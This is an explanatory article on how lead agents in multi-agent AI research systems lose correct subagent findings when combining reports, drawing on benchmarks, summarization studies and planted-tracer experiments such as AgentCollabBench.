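# Findings lost when a lead agent combines its subagents' reports

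## How several agents' reports become one answer

Many AI research systems divide a question among several language-model agents. One of them, the lead agent, assigns the parts, reads the other agents' reports and writes a single answer. The lead agent can receive a correct finding and still leave it out of the answer, especially when only one agent reported it or when it contradicts what the lead agent expected.

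A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, called a harness, lets it act. The model writes a command, such as a web search, and the harness runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. At each step the model works only from the text in its context window, which can hold a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). A long investigation fills the window with search results, dead ends and half-relevant pages.

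A lead agent, also known as an orchestrator or main agent, gives each subagent a short assignment, called a brief. The subagent starts with a fresh context window, works on the brief with its own tools, and returns a report that is usually much shorter than the material it read. The lead agent then combines the reports into one answer, a step known as synthesis. Anthropic's Research system follows this pattern, as do many academic systems. In *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the lead agent receives only the final report from a subagent's run. In the paper's notation, o = r, where r is the report and o is the lead agent's next observation. The same model serves as lead agent and subagent, with a context window of 128,000 tokens for the lead agent and 64,000 for each subagent.

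The main reason to divide work among subagents is to save space in the lead agent's context window. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, gives the example of a research assistant that explores dozens of files and returns only a concise summary to the main conversation. Subagents can also run at the same time, follow specialized instructions, and work with a restricted set of tools. OpenAI's *Subagents*, written for the coding agent Codex, warns of "context pollution", in which noisy intermediate output buries useful information. Dividing the work uses more tokens, as OpenAI notes in the setup guide, because each subagent does its own model and tool work.

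Dividing work among subagents often improves the answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, ran the same models with and without subagents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. With subagents, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 72.3% for Qwen3.8-Max and from 67.4% to 75.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It fell from 59.0% to 58.0% for the smaller Ling-3-Flash before the researchers trained it to delegate. These scores already reflect any findings lost when the reports were combined, so subagents can improve accuracy even when some findings are lost.

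Normally, only the lead agent receives findings from more than one subagent. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a centralized arrangement in which messages run only between the orchestrator and each worker, and *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) describes the same restriction. Under this restriction, a subagent that has found the decisive fact cannot correct another that missed it. Some products are less strict, such as Anthropic's toolkit, which can give subagents a tool for messaging one another.

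### From source page to final answer

Some findings are lost before any agent reads them. A search tool typically retrieves pages, ranks them and extracts a few passages, and the agent sees only those passages. In *Programmatic Search Agents*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced passages that supported the reference answer, or one of the question's conditions, through such a pipeline. They found that 42.7% of these passages entered the pool for extraction but never reached the agent. They then replayed runs up to an omission and swapped in an omitted passage from the same page. The swap raised task success by 16.7 percentage points and reduced later searches by 64.0% when the original result had contained no supporting passage, but it brought no net gain when the result had already contained some support. An omission seems to matter mainly when nothing else contains the evidence, as with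 a fact that only one subagent reports.

Truncation is a simpler cause. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux kernel activity. Its harness cut long tool results at a fixed length, deleting whatever was near the end. Over 720 runs, it truncated 3,827 of 11,189 results. In the truncated results, one data field was preserved in 4.7% of calls and another in 99.3%. The largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window, so space was not the problem. In a controlled test, the agent usually still reached the right answer because it could find the same fact another way, but it made up to 43% more tool calls.

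The subagent then has to turn what it has read into a report. In a separate campaign with 554 workers, Sehgal and colleagues found that 51% stopped exactly at their step limit and 98 passed nothing to the phase that wrote the verdict. That phase could not distinguish an empty hand-off from a search that had found nothing.

The brief a subagent receives also affects its report. In *Hermes* (2026), a system in which agents can delegate over more than one level, a subagent sees only its assigned task and never the original problem, so it has little basis for judging which details the original question makes important. Instructions about length also encourage subagents to leave details out. The prompts in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) tell subagents to "return only the requested output", after which a further model call extracts the bare answer, such as a label or a number, leaving no room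 for qualifications. By contrast, Lan and colleagues require a citation for every important conclusion, and Wu and colleagues also ask for a statement of the remaining uncertainty.

Software may check, label or hold a subagent's report before the lead agent receives it. In Wu and colleagues' system, a verifier (the same model with different instructions) checks each report against its brief and evidence. If the report fails, the subagent goes back to work. Anthropic's toolkit marks a subagent's output as partial if the subagent runs out of turns. If an error ends a subagent early, the toolkit never delivers the error as that subagent's result. Its subagents run in the background by default, and their reports arrive in a later turn. Codex waits until all requested results are available.

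The last step is to combine the reports. In the subagent architecture that *Context Cartography* (2026) examines, the reports sit side by side in the orchestrator's context, and no explicit mechanism fuses them. The model writes new text under whatever instruction the developer chose. *Hermes* asks for at most two concise lines and a final answer. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an instruction to write one response organized by topic instead of summarizing each agent's work, so a lone report no longer has its own place in the answer. In NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, the orchestrator updates a draft after each round of research, two rounds by default, and then writes a polished report, so an early finding has to survive several rewrites. Anthropic warns developers that the lead agent may summarize a subagent's report again, and advises them to ask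 for verbatim text if they need it.

A wrong result can also replace a correct one at this stage. *DynaFlow* (2026) describes failures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in which the verification and final synthesis steps lost or overrode correct intermediate results.

### The lapsed certificate

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a supplier holds a valid quality certificate. The lead agent sends out four subagents, one each to the supplier's website, a trade directory, press coverage, and the register of the body that issues the certificates. Three report that the supplier is certified. The fourth correctly reports that the certificate lapsed in March, but the lead agent's final answer is that the supplier is certified.

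The lapse is a minority finding because fewer subagents report it than support the rival finding. If the lead agent already leaned toward "certified" when the fourth report came in, the lapse is also a contrary finding, meaning that it counts against the current hypothesis. A finding can be contrary without being in the minority, as the lapse would have been if three subagents had reported it to a lead agent that expected a valid certificate.

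In this telling the fourth report exists and reaches the lead agent. Small changes to the story produce the same verdict by other routes.

| Outcome | What happens to the March lapse | What an investigator must read |
|---|---|---|
| Never found | The fourth subagent does not open the register, or the search tool cuts off the line with the date | The register itself and the tool's uncut output |
| Found but left out of the report | The subagent reads the date and reports only "entry found in register" | The subagent's full transcript |
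| Reported but not delivered | The report records the lapse, but a software fault keeps it from the lead agent | The subagent's report beside the lead agent's input |
| Delivered but absent from the answer | The lead agent's context contains the lapse; the answer does not mention it | The lead agent's input beside the answer |
| Present but stripped of its qualification | The answer cites the register entry as further proof of certification and omits the date | The report beside the answer, claim by claim |
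| Rejected with a stated reason | The answer reads "certified" and explains that the supplier renewed in April | The answer, plus the evidence for the reason |

A dropped finding is a correct and relevant finding that appears in a subagent's report but is missing from the final answer, with no reason given. The software may have failed to deliver it to the lead agent, or the lead agent may have received it and left it out. Upstream loss happens before the combining step, so the information never reaches the agent that combines the reports. Synthesis loss happens during that step, when at least one incoming report contains the information but the combined output does not. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) gives a real example of synthesis loss, in which one of three incoming outputs contained a data-retention rule that is absent from the combined plan.

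The stripped version is easy to misclassify because someone who searches the answer for the word "register" would count the finding as preserved, even though the part that mattered is missing. If the fourth report contained the March date, leaving it out is a synthesis loss, even if the rest of the finding survives.

Rejecting a finding for a stated reason is different from dropping it, since weighing conflicting reports is part of the lead agent's job. The reason may be a bad one. Perhaps no renewal took place in April, or the renewal covered another factory. The answer is then wrong, but the buyer knows that a contrary report exists and can check the argument against it, which would be impossible if the finding had been dropped. If the reason appears only in the lead agent's working log, only someone with access to the log, such as an auditor, can assess it.

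If someone later establishes that the certificate had lapsed, the bare answer "certified" is shown to be wrong, but not which step failed. Citation checks do not help much. NVIDIA's system compares every citation in the finished report with a registry of the sources its tools retrieved, and removes any citation without a match. The documented check runs only from the report to the registry, so it would miss a retrieved register page that the report never cites.

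Logs are better evidence, but they also miss some losses. Sehgal and colleagues point out that a run log records what a tool delivered to the model, so it cannot show what was lost before reaching the log. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives its judges the execution log, the files the agent produced and a sealed ground truth, because some failures leave no "signature in the final report".

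Other evaluations sort failures by stage. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) labels each part of a run by its function, with separate labels for choosing among candidates and for writing the final answer. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) tests the evidence, intermediate claims and final answer in turn, and found most failures in the first two. Writing the answer was comparatively easy once a system had organized its evidence into supported claims. This is a reason not to assume that the last step is at fault, although forming claims from scattered evidence is also a large part of what a lead agent does.

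Asking a model whether the fourth report made any difference may be an unreliable substitute for tracing its effect. Lu and colleagues tested a similar shortcut on PlanCraft, a planning task set in Minecraft. Judge models estimated how a team would perform without certain agents, and the researchers then removed those agents and ran the system. The estimates disagreed with the real outcome in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the judges predicted success where the reduced team failed. In the centralized arrangement, all four judge models had a negative R², so guessing the average every time would have been more accurate. Planning in Minecraft is quite different from reading reports, but the result favors rerunning the system without the report over asking a model to estimate its effect.

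### How losses multiply

A finding reaches the final answer only if it survives every stage, so the survival rates multiply. If, hypothetically, 90% of the subagents' findings enter their reports and 80% of those survive synthesis, the answer contains 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the findings. A second combining layer that also keeps 80% leaves 57.6%. With a reporting rate r and k layers that each keep a share s, the answer contains r × sᵏ of the findings.

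Each rate in the product must refer to the findings that reach that stage, and an average can hide uneven losses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three quarters of the findings appear in several reports and survive a combining layer 95% of the time, while the other quarter appear in a single report and survive 35% of the time. The average for the first layer is still 80%. With a 90% reporting rate and two combining layers, about 81% of the findings in several reports remain, compared with about 11% of those in a single report. Overall, 64% of findings remain, more than the 58% above, despite the heavy loss of findings that only one subagent reported.

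A finding is less likely to be lost when several subagents discover it, even if the lead agent treats every report alike. If each subagent independently has a 90% chance of reporting a fact it discovers, a fact that only one subagent discovers has a 10% chance of being left out of the reports, while a fact that three discover has a 0.1% chance.

Some systems combine reports in several layers. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) joins worker reports into an evidence memo, combines such results at intermediate nodes, and combines them again at the root to produce the answer. Multiplying the layers' retention rates slightly overstates the loss when a lead agent can send out another subagent to recover a missing fact. In Qian and colleagues' runs, however, later searches recovered only a minority of the passages that the pipeline had initially omitted.

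The closest measurement of repeated condensing comes from a chain of agents, each writing a note for the next, rather than from a lead agent with subagents. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small game worlds with hidden rules and compared one agent that played eight rounds with eight agents that played one round each and inherited a 300-character note. On the ten worlds where the model gpt-6.1-sol lost most, the single agent averaged 4.24 points out of 5 in the later rounds and the chain averaged 1.65. When each writer could also consult the full record of earlier rounds, with the same 300-character limit, the chain's score rose to 3.47, so most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. For the weaker gpt-5.6-terra, the repeated summarizing accounted for only 40% of the loss, and a single compression accounted for about as much.

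Liu also graded the notes fact by fact, across all the worlds. A fact that gpt-6.1-sol stated correctly in one note was correct in the next note 89% of the time, while a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. Less was lost by dropping facts already written down than by missing rules that no single writer had seen enough of the game to work out.

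## What language models leave out when they condense several documents

Combining subagents' reports resembles multi-document summarization, in which a language model condenses several texts about one subject into a shorter one. Summarization experiments are easier to interpret than agent runs because the experimenter knows exactly which texts the model received, and can therefore tell what it left out.

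### Conflicting and minority views

Film critics often disagree openly, so their reviews are a convenient test of whether summaries preserve disagreement. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) had five models summarize critics' film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. For about 40% of the films, critics took opposite views of at least one aspect, such as the plot or the pacing. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on several criteria, including contrast, which measures how explicitly a summary presents critics' disagreements.

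The researchers compared three procedures. With direct fusion, the model combined all the reviews into one text. With question answering, it answered a series of questions about the reviews and wrote the summary from its answers. With belief merging, the writing model did no combining at all. Another model recorded each critic's opinion of seven aspects of the film, an algorithm found the set of verdicts that disagreed least with the critics as a group, and the writing model put those verdicts into prose. The contrast scores for the four open models were:

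| Model | Direct fusion | Question answering | Belief merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 1.95 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 2.13 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 2.78 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 2.66 | 6.71 |

GPT-5 scored 6.66 with direct fusion, about the same as the much smaller Qwen models. For those models, the procedure mattered more than size. Qwen3 14B's score fell from 6.36 to 2.66 when it wrote from its own answers to questions, which is close to what a lead agent does when it writes from answers to its briefs. But the question-answering summaries were also weak in other ways, and often contained claims that the reviews did not support.

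Belief merging helped the Llama models, which suggests that they could describe a disagreement once something else had identified it. It did not help GPT-5, whose contrast score was 5.35 when it combined the merged verdicts instead of the reviews. Merging also discards detail, because the writing model receives only a positive, negative or mixed verdict on each aspect and never sees an individual critic's particular objection.

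These scores come from a model judge, so 6.66 out of 10 does not mean that two thirds of the disagreements survived. The researchers also read the summaries of 50 films on which the scores diverged. They found that the Llama models often flattened disagreement under direct fusion, while GPT-5 was the most systematic in separating majority from minority views. BERTScore, a standard automatic measure that compares a summary's wording and meaning with a reference text, did not detect this problem. It stayed between 0.80 and 0.87 and was highest for Qwen3 4B with question answering, where the contrast score was only 2.78.

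*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested much larger inputs, giving models 1,000 opinions at a time on tariff policy or on how AI changes people's lives. Participants had reported whether they thought their own view was a minority one. Here too, every model's summaries represented the minority opinions less well, on average, than the others. Some of this gap is expected, because a short summary cannot include most of 1,000 opinions, and a proportionate one gives a rare view little space.

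*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) distinguishes fairness within a single summary from fairness across many summaries, and cites earlier studies in which language models struggled with both. A system that favors positive reviews in half its summaries and negative reviews in the other half could look balanced overall. The user of a research system usually sees only one answer, so fairness within that answer is the relevant kind.

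When documents contradict each other, the language each is written in can affect which claim a model reports. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed contradictory statements in different languages inside a large amount of unrelated text and asked models to retrieve the information. The models favored some languages over others, and the preference was surprisingly consistent across models. A lead agent whose subagents quote sources in several languages may have the same bias.

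*Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang et al., 2023) uses a prompt that tells the model to summarize only the diverse and conflicting information in a set of news articles and to leave out whatever all the articles agree on. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) largely reuses this prompt. A lead agent usually has the opposite instruction, to produce one coherent answer, so tests with this prompt probably show models at their most attentive to conflict.

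### Position in the input

The 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported that models made better use of information at the beginning or end of a long input than of information in the middle. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) still listed this as a critical limitation in summarization, where some researchers call it the "middle curse". Summarizing each part before the whole has reduced the effect, with varying success. A lead agent with subagents also summarizes in stages, so position may still matter even when the reading is divided. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites 2025 work by Zhu and colleagues in which the order of contributions affected the summaries.

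The size of the effect in 2026 models is much less clear, especially when the input is a few short reports instead of a very long document. If the effect persists, findings that appear in only one report are more likely to be lost. Suppose four reports are in random order and a model tends to overlook the middle two. A finding in only one report has a 50% chance of being in the middle, while a finding in three reports always appears at least once at the beginning or end. Position alone could then make a model seem to follow the majority.

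The order in which the lead agent receives reports often depends on which subagent finishes first. After several rounds of research, early reports end up between the original question and the newest results. Developers can test whether position affects the answer by giving the lead agent the same reports in a different order and comparing the answers. Kurfali and Östling (2025) used a related design, placing conflicting statements in a long text to study the effects of position and repetition.

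### Qualifications and limits of scope

A summary can keep a finding but omit the words that limit it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their source texts: 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals. Each summary covered a single text, so findings from different sources did not compete for inclusion.

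The researchers looked for three ways a summary might broaden a conclusion: turning a result about the participants in a study into a statement about a whole category of people, changing the past tense into the present, or turning a description into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. The Llama 3.3 70B summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the dose, the period, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

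With the models combined, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. The differences between models were large. The table gives the share of texts containing at least one broad conclusion, for the 100 medical abstracts:

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request that also warns against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
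| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion, and most of the models given the instruction did worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, but they did not test this. Setting the temperature (which controls the randomness of the output) to 0 instead of 0.7 reduced the odds by 76%. They also report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 20% to 40% and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064).

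Most of the errors made the conclusions broader. With the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3, and Llama 3.3 70B broadened 71 and narrowed 2. Comparing several such summaries would therefore not cancel the errors out. If three subagents each leave out the conditions stated in a different source, their reports will agree more closely than the sources do.

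Expert human writers did better than the models. For the 100 medical articles, the researchers compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which specialists write for other specialists. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The gap might have been smaller if press officers or journalists had written the human summaries.

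A broader statement may still be true, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified it. Some changes of tense are harmless, but the tense matters for the supplier's certificate because "the certificate was valid until March" and "the certificate is valid" lead the buyer to opposite decisions.

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Newer models do not necessarily broaden conclusions less often. In the study, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B all did so more often than the older models.

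### What a length limit removes

When length is limited, models follow a pattern in choosing what to keep. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) asked 13 models to summarize the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The documents included 200 abstracts of randomized medical trials, along with sections of research papers and transcripts of meetings. To track what disappeared, the researchers listed questions that each kind of document usually answers, such as which condition a trial treated, and split each document's answer into separate claims. A question's score was the share of those claims that the summary supported, so four claims out of five gave a score of 0.8.

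For the medical trials, the subject of the study and the condition treated scored relatively well even in 10-word summaries. The study design and the statistical significance of the results, which readers need to judge how far to trust the result, appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Even longer summaries lost some information. The abstracts averaged 290 words, and GPT-4o's 200-word summaries had an average score of 0.81. Llama 3.1 scored 0.71 at about the same length.

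Only 26% of the trial abstracts mentioned adverse effects, but the summaries represented them fairly consistently when they did. This is some evidence against the idea that models simply discard unusual information. However, the comparison was between topics across many unrelated trials, so the result may not apply to a fact that appears in only one of several reports on the same question.

The models were also consistent across repeated runs. When the researchers generated each summary five times, agreement on which claims to include was about 0.80 for the trial abstracts and 0.75 for the other documents, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Running the same model again over the same reports will therefore tend to leave out much the same material. Asking the model beforehand what is important is not a good check either, because the models' ratings of each question's importance did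 not match what they kept. Their choices also matched the ratings of 18 human experts only weakly.

These results come from single documents and models from 2023 and 2024, but they make very short reports look risky. The lead agent in *Hermes* is told to answer in at most two concise lines, which is at the short end of the range, where study design and significance had mostly disappeared.

*Self-Manager* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much information research agents lose when they condense their own working material. A model judge listed the pieces of information in an agent's context before and after each change to it. ReSum, which summarizes its history, lost 25.23% of the pieces per change. FoldAgent, which condenses each finished subtask, lost 19.24%. The Self-Manager agent, which gives subtasks to threads with separate contexts, much as a lead agent uses subagents, lost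 11.53%.

The agents with lower loss rates changed their context more often (2.7 times per task for ReSum, 5.6 for FoldAgent and 7.0 for Self-Manager), so they did not necessarily lose less per task. A lower loss rate also does not reliably predict a better final report. ReSum lost more at each change than FoldAgent but scored higher on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 long research tasks (42.77 overall against 41.79). The loss rate gives every piece of information equal weight, whether it is a passing detail or the decisive date.

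### The case for heavy compression

If most of what an agent reads is useless for the answer, losing most of it should do little harm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PARALLELMUSE*, make this argument for systems that run several agents on the same question. They treat research as the discovery of entities (people, places, documents and so on) and the connections between them. The redundancy of a run is then

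redundancy = 1 − (entities useful for the answer ÷ all entities found).

An agent that found 100 entities but needed only 8 of them would have a redundancy of 0.92. Li and colleagues found high redundancy in every model they examined and concluded that the runs could be compressed with almost no loss of the information needed to derive the answer.

ParallelMuse turns each run into a structured report that keeps the plan for dividing the problem, the tools and settings used, the partial answers, and the reasoning that connects them to the final answer. The report omits repeated tool output and steps that led nowhere. A model then reads all the reports, eight by default, and chooses an answer without searching further. Li and colleagues instruct the model not to treat agreement between reports as sufficient evidence that an answer is correct, because they expect the right answer to be in the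 minority on many hard questions.

The compression cut the text given to the combining model by up to 99%, and accuracy rose. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, single runs by GPT-OSS-120B were correct 34.9% of the time. A majority vote among eight runs reached 48.5%, and ParallelMuse reached 56.5%. Part of that gain came from ParallelMuse choosing more carefully where to explore. But when only the method of choosing an answer varied and the eight runs stayed the same, the compressed reports still produced the largest improvement. To beat a majority vote on identical runs, the combining model must sometimes have given a correct answer that the vote rejected, so at least some minority answers survived the compression and were chosen.

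However, the high redundancy shows only that a short, sufficient report exists, not that the model will write it. GPT-4.1 was given the correct answer before it labeled entities as useful. The model that writes a report during a real run does not have the correct answer, and it keeps whatever supports the answer its run reached. In a run that wrongly concluded "certified", the lapse in March could look like a step that led nowhere.

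One of the paper's comparisons suggests that information does get lost when a model combines several runs. When GPT-OSS-20B compressed and combined its own runs, 49.0% of the answers were correct. When GPT-5 compressed and combined GPT-OSS-20B's runs, accuracy rose to 55.5%. GPT-5 may have added some knowledge of its own, but the smaller model had probably failed to use correct information that was already in the runs.

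*Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) compresses even more and records contradictions. Its subagents, called Searchers, return full traces of their work to a lead agent called the Navigator. The Navigator builds a graph of tentative claims and pieces of evidence, each piece stored with its web address. It connects them with links marked +1 for support or −1 for contradiction, and counts each web page once, so ten Searchers reading the same page count as one source. It then labels every claim as supported, contradicted or unverified, and a contradicted claim prompts another search to settle the conflict. Finally, the Navigator clears its working context and writes the answer from the question and a compact view of the graph.

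With 64 Searchers, this process reduced 25.6 million tokens of search output to a view of 21,500 tokens, a ratio of about 1,200 to 1. The graph still retained enough to answer most of the questions on BrowseComp, where accuracy rose from 55.0% for one Searcher working alone to 86.2%.

The researchers also tested the graph's format with eight initial Searchers, changing only what the Navigator received when it wrote the answer. Accuracy was 74.5% with the full graph, 72.0% without the support and contradiction marks and most of the other annotations, and 69.3% with the same evidence and claims as plain text. Marking contradictions may therefore be useful, but the drop without the marks was only 2.5 points and could have come from removing the other annotations.

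Even the plain-text version scored well above the 56.5% of a 35-billion-parameter model that combined eight runs in one step. Argus's advantage seems to come mostly from the follow-up searches and the Navigator's training, and less from the graph's format. In one published example, the first Searcher returned a wrong name that two sources appeared to support. The Navigator asked for alternative candidates, and another Searcher found the right one, along with evidence that ruled out the first. This contrary evidence changed the answer, but it came from a search the Navigator requested, so the example does not show how often contrary evidence already in a trace reaches the graph.

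Neither paper measured how often contrary findings were kept. Both scored the final answer, mostly on questions with one short correct answer, which a system can get right while dropping evidence that a reader of a longer report would want. A direct test would take runs that contain evidence against the system's answer and count how often that evidence remained in the compressed reports or the graph. It would have to count correct and incorrect answers separately, because discarding evidence against a correct answer may be good judgment.

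### From a summarizer to a lead agent

Summarization studies are most useful as a baseline for judging lead agents. Even models without a plan or a hypothesis understate disagreement, broaden conclusions and drop details of method when space is short. So if a lead agent's answer omits a contrary finding, the omission alone is not evidence that the agent was protecting its hypothesis, because it might have dropped the finding even without one.

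The size of the baseline is harder to apply to subagents' reports. A faithful summary of a film's reception should include minority opinions because they are a legitimate part of the critical response, but a minority report about a certificate may be wrong. One report among four also makes up 25% of the items, compared with 0.1% for one opinion among 1,000, so it should be harder to overlook.

Dividing the work also makes repetition a weaker sign of importance. Film critics all review the same film, so a point that many of them make is probably central to its reception. But subagents often have different assignments, and a finding may appear in only one report because only one subagent was assigned to look for it. A model that judges importance by repetition would then undervalue much of what its subagents found.

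Unlike a summarizer, a lead agent that notices a conflict between reports can send out another subagent, as the Navigator does. But it has also written the briefs, read earlier reports and perhaps settled on a likely answer before the last report arrives. Summarization studies cover only models that have no such expectation. To measure its effect, an experimenter would have to give a model the same reports with and without a prior hypothesis and compare what it leaves out.

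## Experiments that give a fact to one agent and follow it

An experimenter can find out where a fact disappears by giving it to a single agent and checking the later messages for it. The experimenter fixes in advance which facts the answer needs and which agents have them, whereas nobody knows either for certain in an ordinary research run.

### What chance alone predicts

Research on human groups provides a baseline. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus reported that groups often fail to pool information that only one member holds. Stasser and colleagues later explained this with the collective information sampling model, which treats a discussion as a series of draws from what the members know. Suppose each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. All k members who know it stay silent with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the fact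 surfaces with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.4, in a group of six, a fact that one member knows comes up 40% of the time, a fact that three members know comes up 78% of the time, and a fact that everyone knows comes up 95% of the time. Shared facts come up more often in the model because more members can mention them, not because members distrust facts that only one of them knows.

The model fits subagents writing their reports fairly well, because each decides on its own what to include. Its weak point is the assumption of independence, because subagents that run on the same language model may all omit a fact for the same reason.

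A lead agent reading finished reports is a different case because every fact in them has already surfaced and a single reader makes the selection. A fact in three reports therefore does not get three independent chances. The lead agent might merge duplicates and treat every distinct fact alike, so repetition would make no difference. Or it might take repetition as confirmation and favor the majority more strongly than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out prior expectations about the answer and doubts about whether a report is true.

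Still, the formula means that a higher loss rate for lone facts does not by itself show a bias against them.

### A planted identifier

*AgentCollabBench* has 900 tasks that imitate teamwork in software engineering, data engineering and DevOps (deploying and running software). In 232 of them, the researchers gave one agent at the start of the process a unique identifier, called a tracer, that later agents should copy exactly. A typical tracer is DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5. A program then searched the agents' outputs for that string.

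The tasks use five kinds of layout. In a linear chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a branching tree, work spreads from one agent to several. In a converging layout, several branches feed into one final agent. This layout is the closest match to a lead agent reading subagents' reports. In a fully connected layout, every agent sends messages to every other. Custom graphs cover everything else, including layouts with loops.

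To score a run, the researchers numbered the layers of agents from 0 and calculated

score = deepest layer whose output contains the tracer ÷ deepest layer in the task.

In a chain of four agents, numbered 0 to 3, a tracer that last appears in agent 2's output scores 2/3. An average score of 49.4% therefore means that tracers got about halfway along the chain on average, not that 49.4% of them survived.

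| Layout | GPT 4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear chain | 75.9% | 83.9% | 97.4% | 48.3% |
| Branching tree | 77.4% | 76.1% | 91.1% | 49.3% |
| Converging | 49.4% | 64.4% | 81.7% | 20.7% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Custom graph | 96.2% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 90.4% |

All four models did worst in the converging layout. The perfect scores in the fully connected layout are weak evidence of how carefully the models relay facts, because every agent there gets messages directly from the one that has the tracer. Systems that pass files between agents instead of retellings have a similar advantage.

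The researchers also counted losses per hop. For every link from one agent to another where the sender's output contained the tracer, they checked whether the receiver's output did too. There were 45 converging tasks for each model. The researchers read the traces of the converging runs in which the tracer failed to reach the last layer, and sorted them by where it disappeared.

| | GPT 4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
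|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per hop, linear chain | 16% | 8% | 3% | 40% |
| Loss per hop, converging | 33% | 27% | 16% | 65% |
| Failed converging runs | 25 | 19 | 10 | 36 |
| – synthesis loss | 11 | 8 | 6 | 22 |
| – upstream loss | 8 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| – loss after the branches met | 6 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Half of the 180 converging runs failed. Synthesis loss accounts for 47 of the 90 failures, or about a quarter of all converging runs. In 21 of the 22 upstream losses, the agent that received the tracer never wrote it in any message. The other 21 failed runs lost the tracer at a later agent. Some of these may also be losses at a combining step, if the later agent had several inputs.

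In one published trace, two agents running on GPT 4.1 mini sent their work to a third, which had to write a deployment manifest, a file that specifies how the Kubernetes system should run a piece of software. The first agent included the tracer CONTAINER-SECURITY-REGISTRY-SCAN-2024, labeled it a "Critical Security Constraint", and required every software image to come from an approved private registry. The third agent wrote a complete manifest, with the number of copies to run, the update strategy and the resource limits, but mentioned neither the tracer nor the registry rule.

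The rule was lost despite its warning label. It appeared in one of only two inputs, so the loss can't be explained by a majority of inputs omitting it. A person reading only the manifest would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

### Does combining cause the loss?

The researchers conclude that an agent weighing competing inputs discards constraints that only a minority branch carries. Their data clearly show that tracers disappear where branches meet, but the reason is less certain.

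The researchers deliberately built each task for a single layout, to keep the teams realistic, and never ran the same task in another layout. Converging tasks may therefore differ from chain tasks in other ways, such as how much the last agent has to write, although the comparison does balance subject area and complexity. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers varied how isolated the agents were, and the average score fell from 72.7% to 60.5% and then 36.0% as isolation increased. This is good evidence that communication structure matters, but it does not show the effect of the combining step in particular.

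Scores differ significantly among the five layouts in all four models, partly because the fully connected and custom layouts have near-perfect results. The statistical evidence that converging layouts lose more than chain or branching layouts is borderline. In GPT 4.1 mini, the p-value after correction for multiple comparisons is 0.058 for converging against chain, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.044 for converging against branching. The difference is probably real, since all four models lost more in converging layouts on both measures.

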